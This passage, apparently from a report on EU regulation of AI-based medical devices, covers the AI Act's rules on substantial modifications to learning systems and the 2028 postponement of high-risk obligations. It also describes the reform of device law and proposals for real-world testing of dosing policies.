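European rules are less settled, because medical software falls under both the EU's medical device law and its AI Act. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a provision similar to the US plans. A "substantial modification" to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, but if the system keeps learning after release, changes that its provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count. The industry association MedTech Europe has complained that EU rules do not clearly define "substantial modification", according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus and AI Act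 updates*. A company that plans frequent updates may therefore not know which ones need a new assessment.

In June 2026, the European Parliament gave final approval to amendments that postpone some of the AI Act's obligations (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026). The high-risk requirements will now apply to medical technologies from 2 August 2028, according to MedTech Europe.

Parliament wanted to put the AI requirements into medical device law, so that manufacturers would have a single set of rules. MedTech Europe reports that the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping parallel requirements under AI law and medical device law, and prevailed.

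A separate reform of medical device law could still change this. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The proposal would do this by moving the device regulations to a different section of an annex to the AI Act (St John Lynch, Loughran and colleagues, 2026, *A Single Regulatory Framework for AI‑Enabled Medical Devices*).

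Parliament's public health committee has kept most of the proposal, as RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports. The full parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

The delay could leave patients without some protections for longer. An expert quoted by Medical Device Network says it is unclear when, or even whether, all the AI Act's requirements will become part of device law. He considers the human oversight requirement essential. It matters for learned dosing policies because a doctor who reviews a dose may be able to stop a mistake that earlier tests missed.

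The Commission also wanted to make live testing easier. Under its original amendments to the AI Act, developers could test certain high-risk systems, including medical devices, in real-world conditions at any time before putting them on the market, according to Sidley's *EU Digital Omnibus* (2025). Such tests could reveal problems that old records and simulators miss, but would expose patients to policies not yet approved for sale. Tests of insulin or sepsis policies would need the same consent, supervision and rules for stopping early as any other trial.
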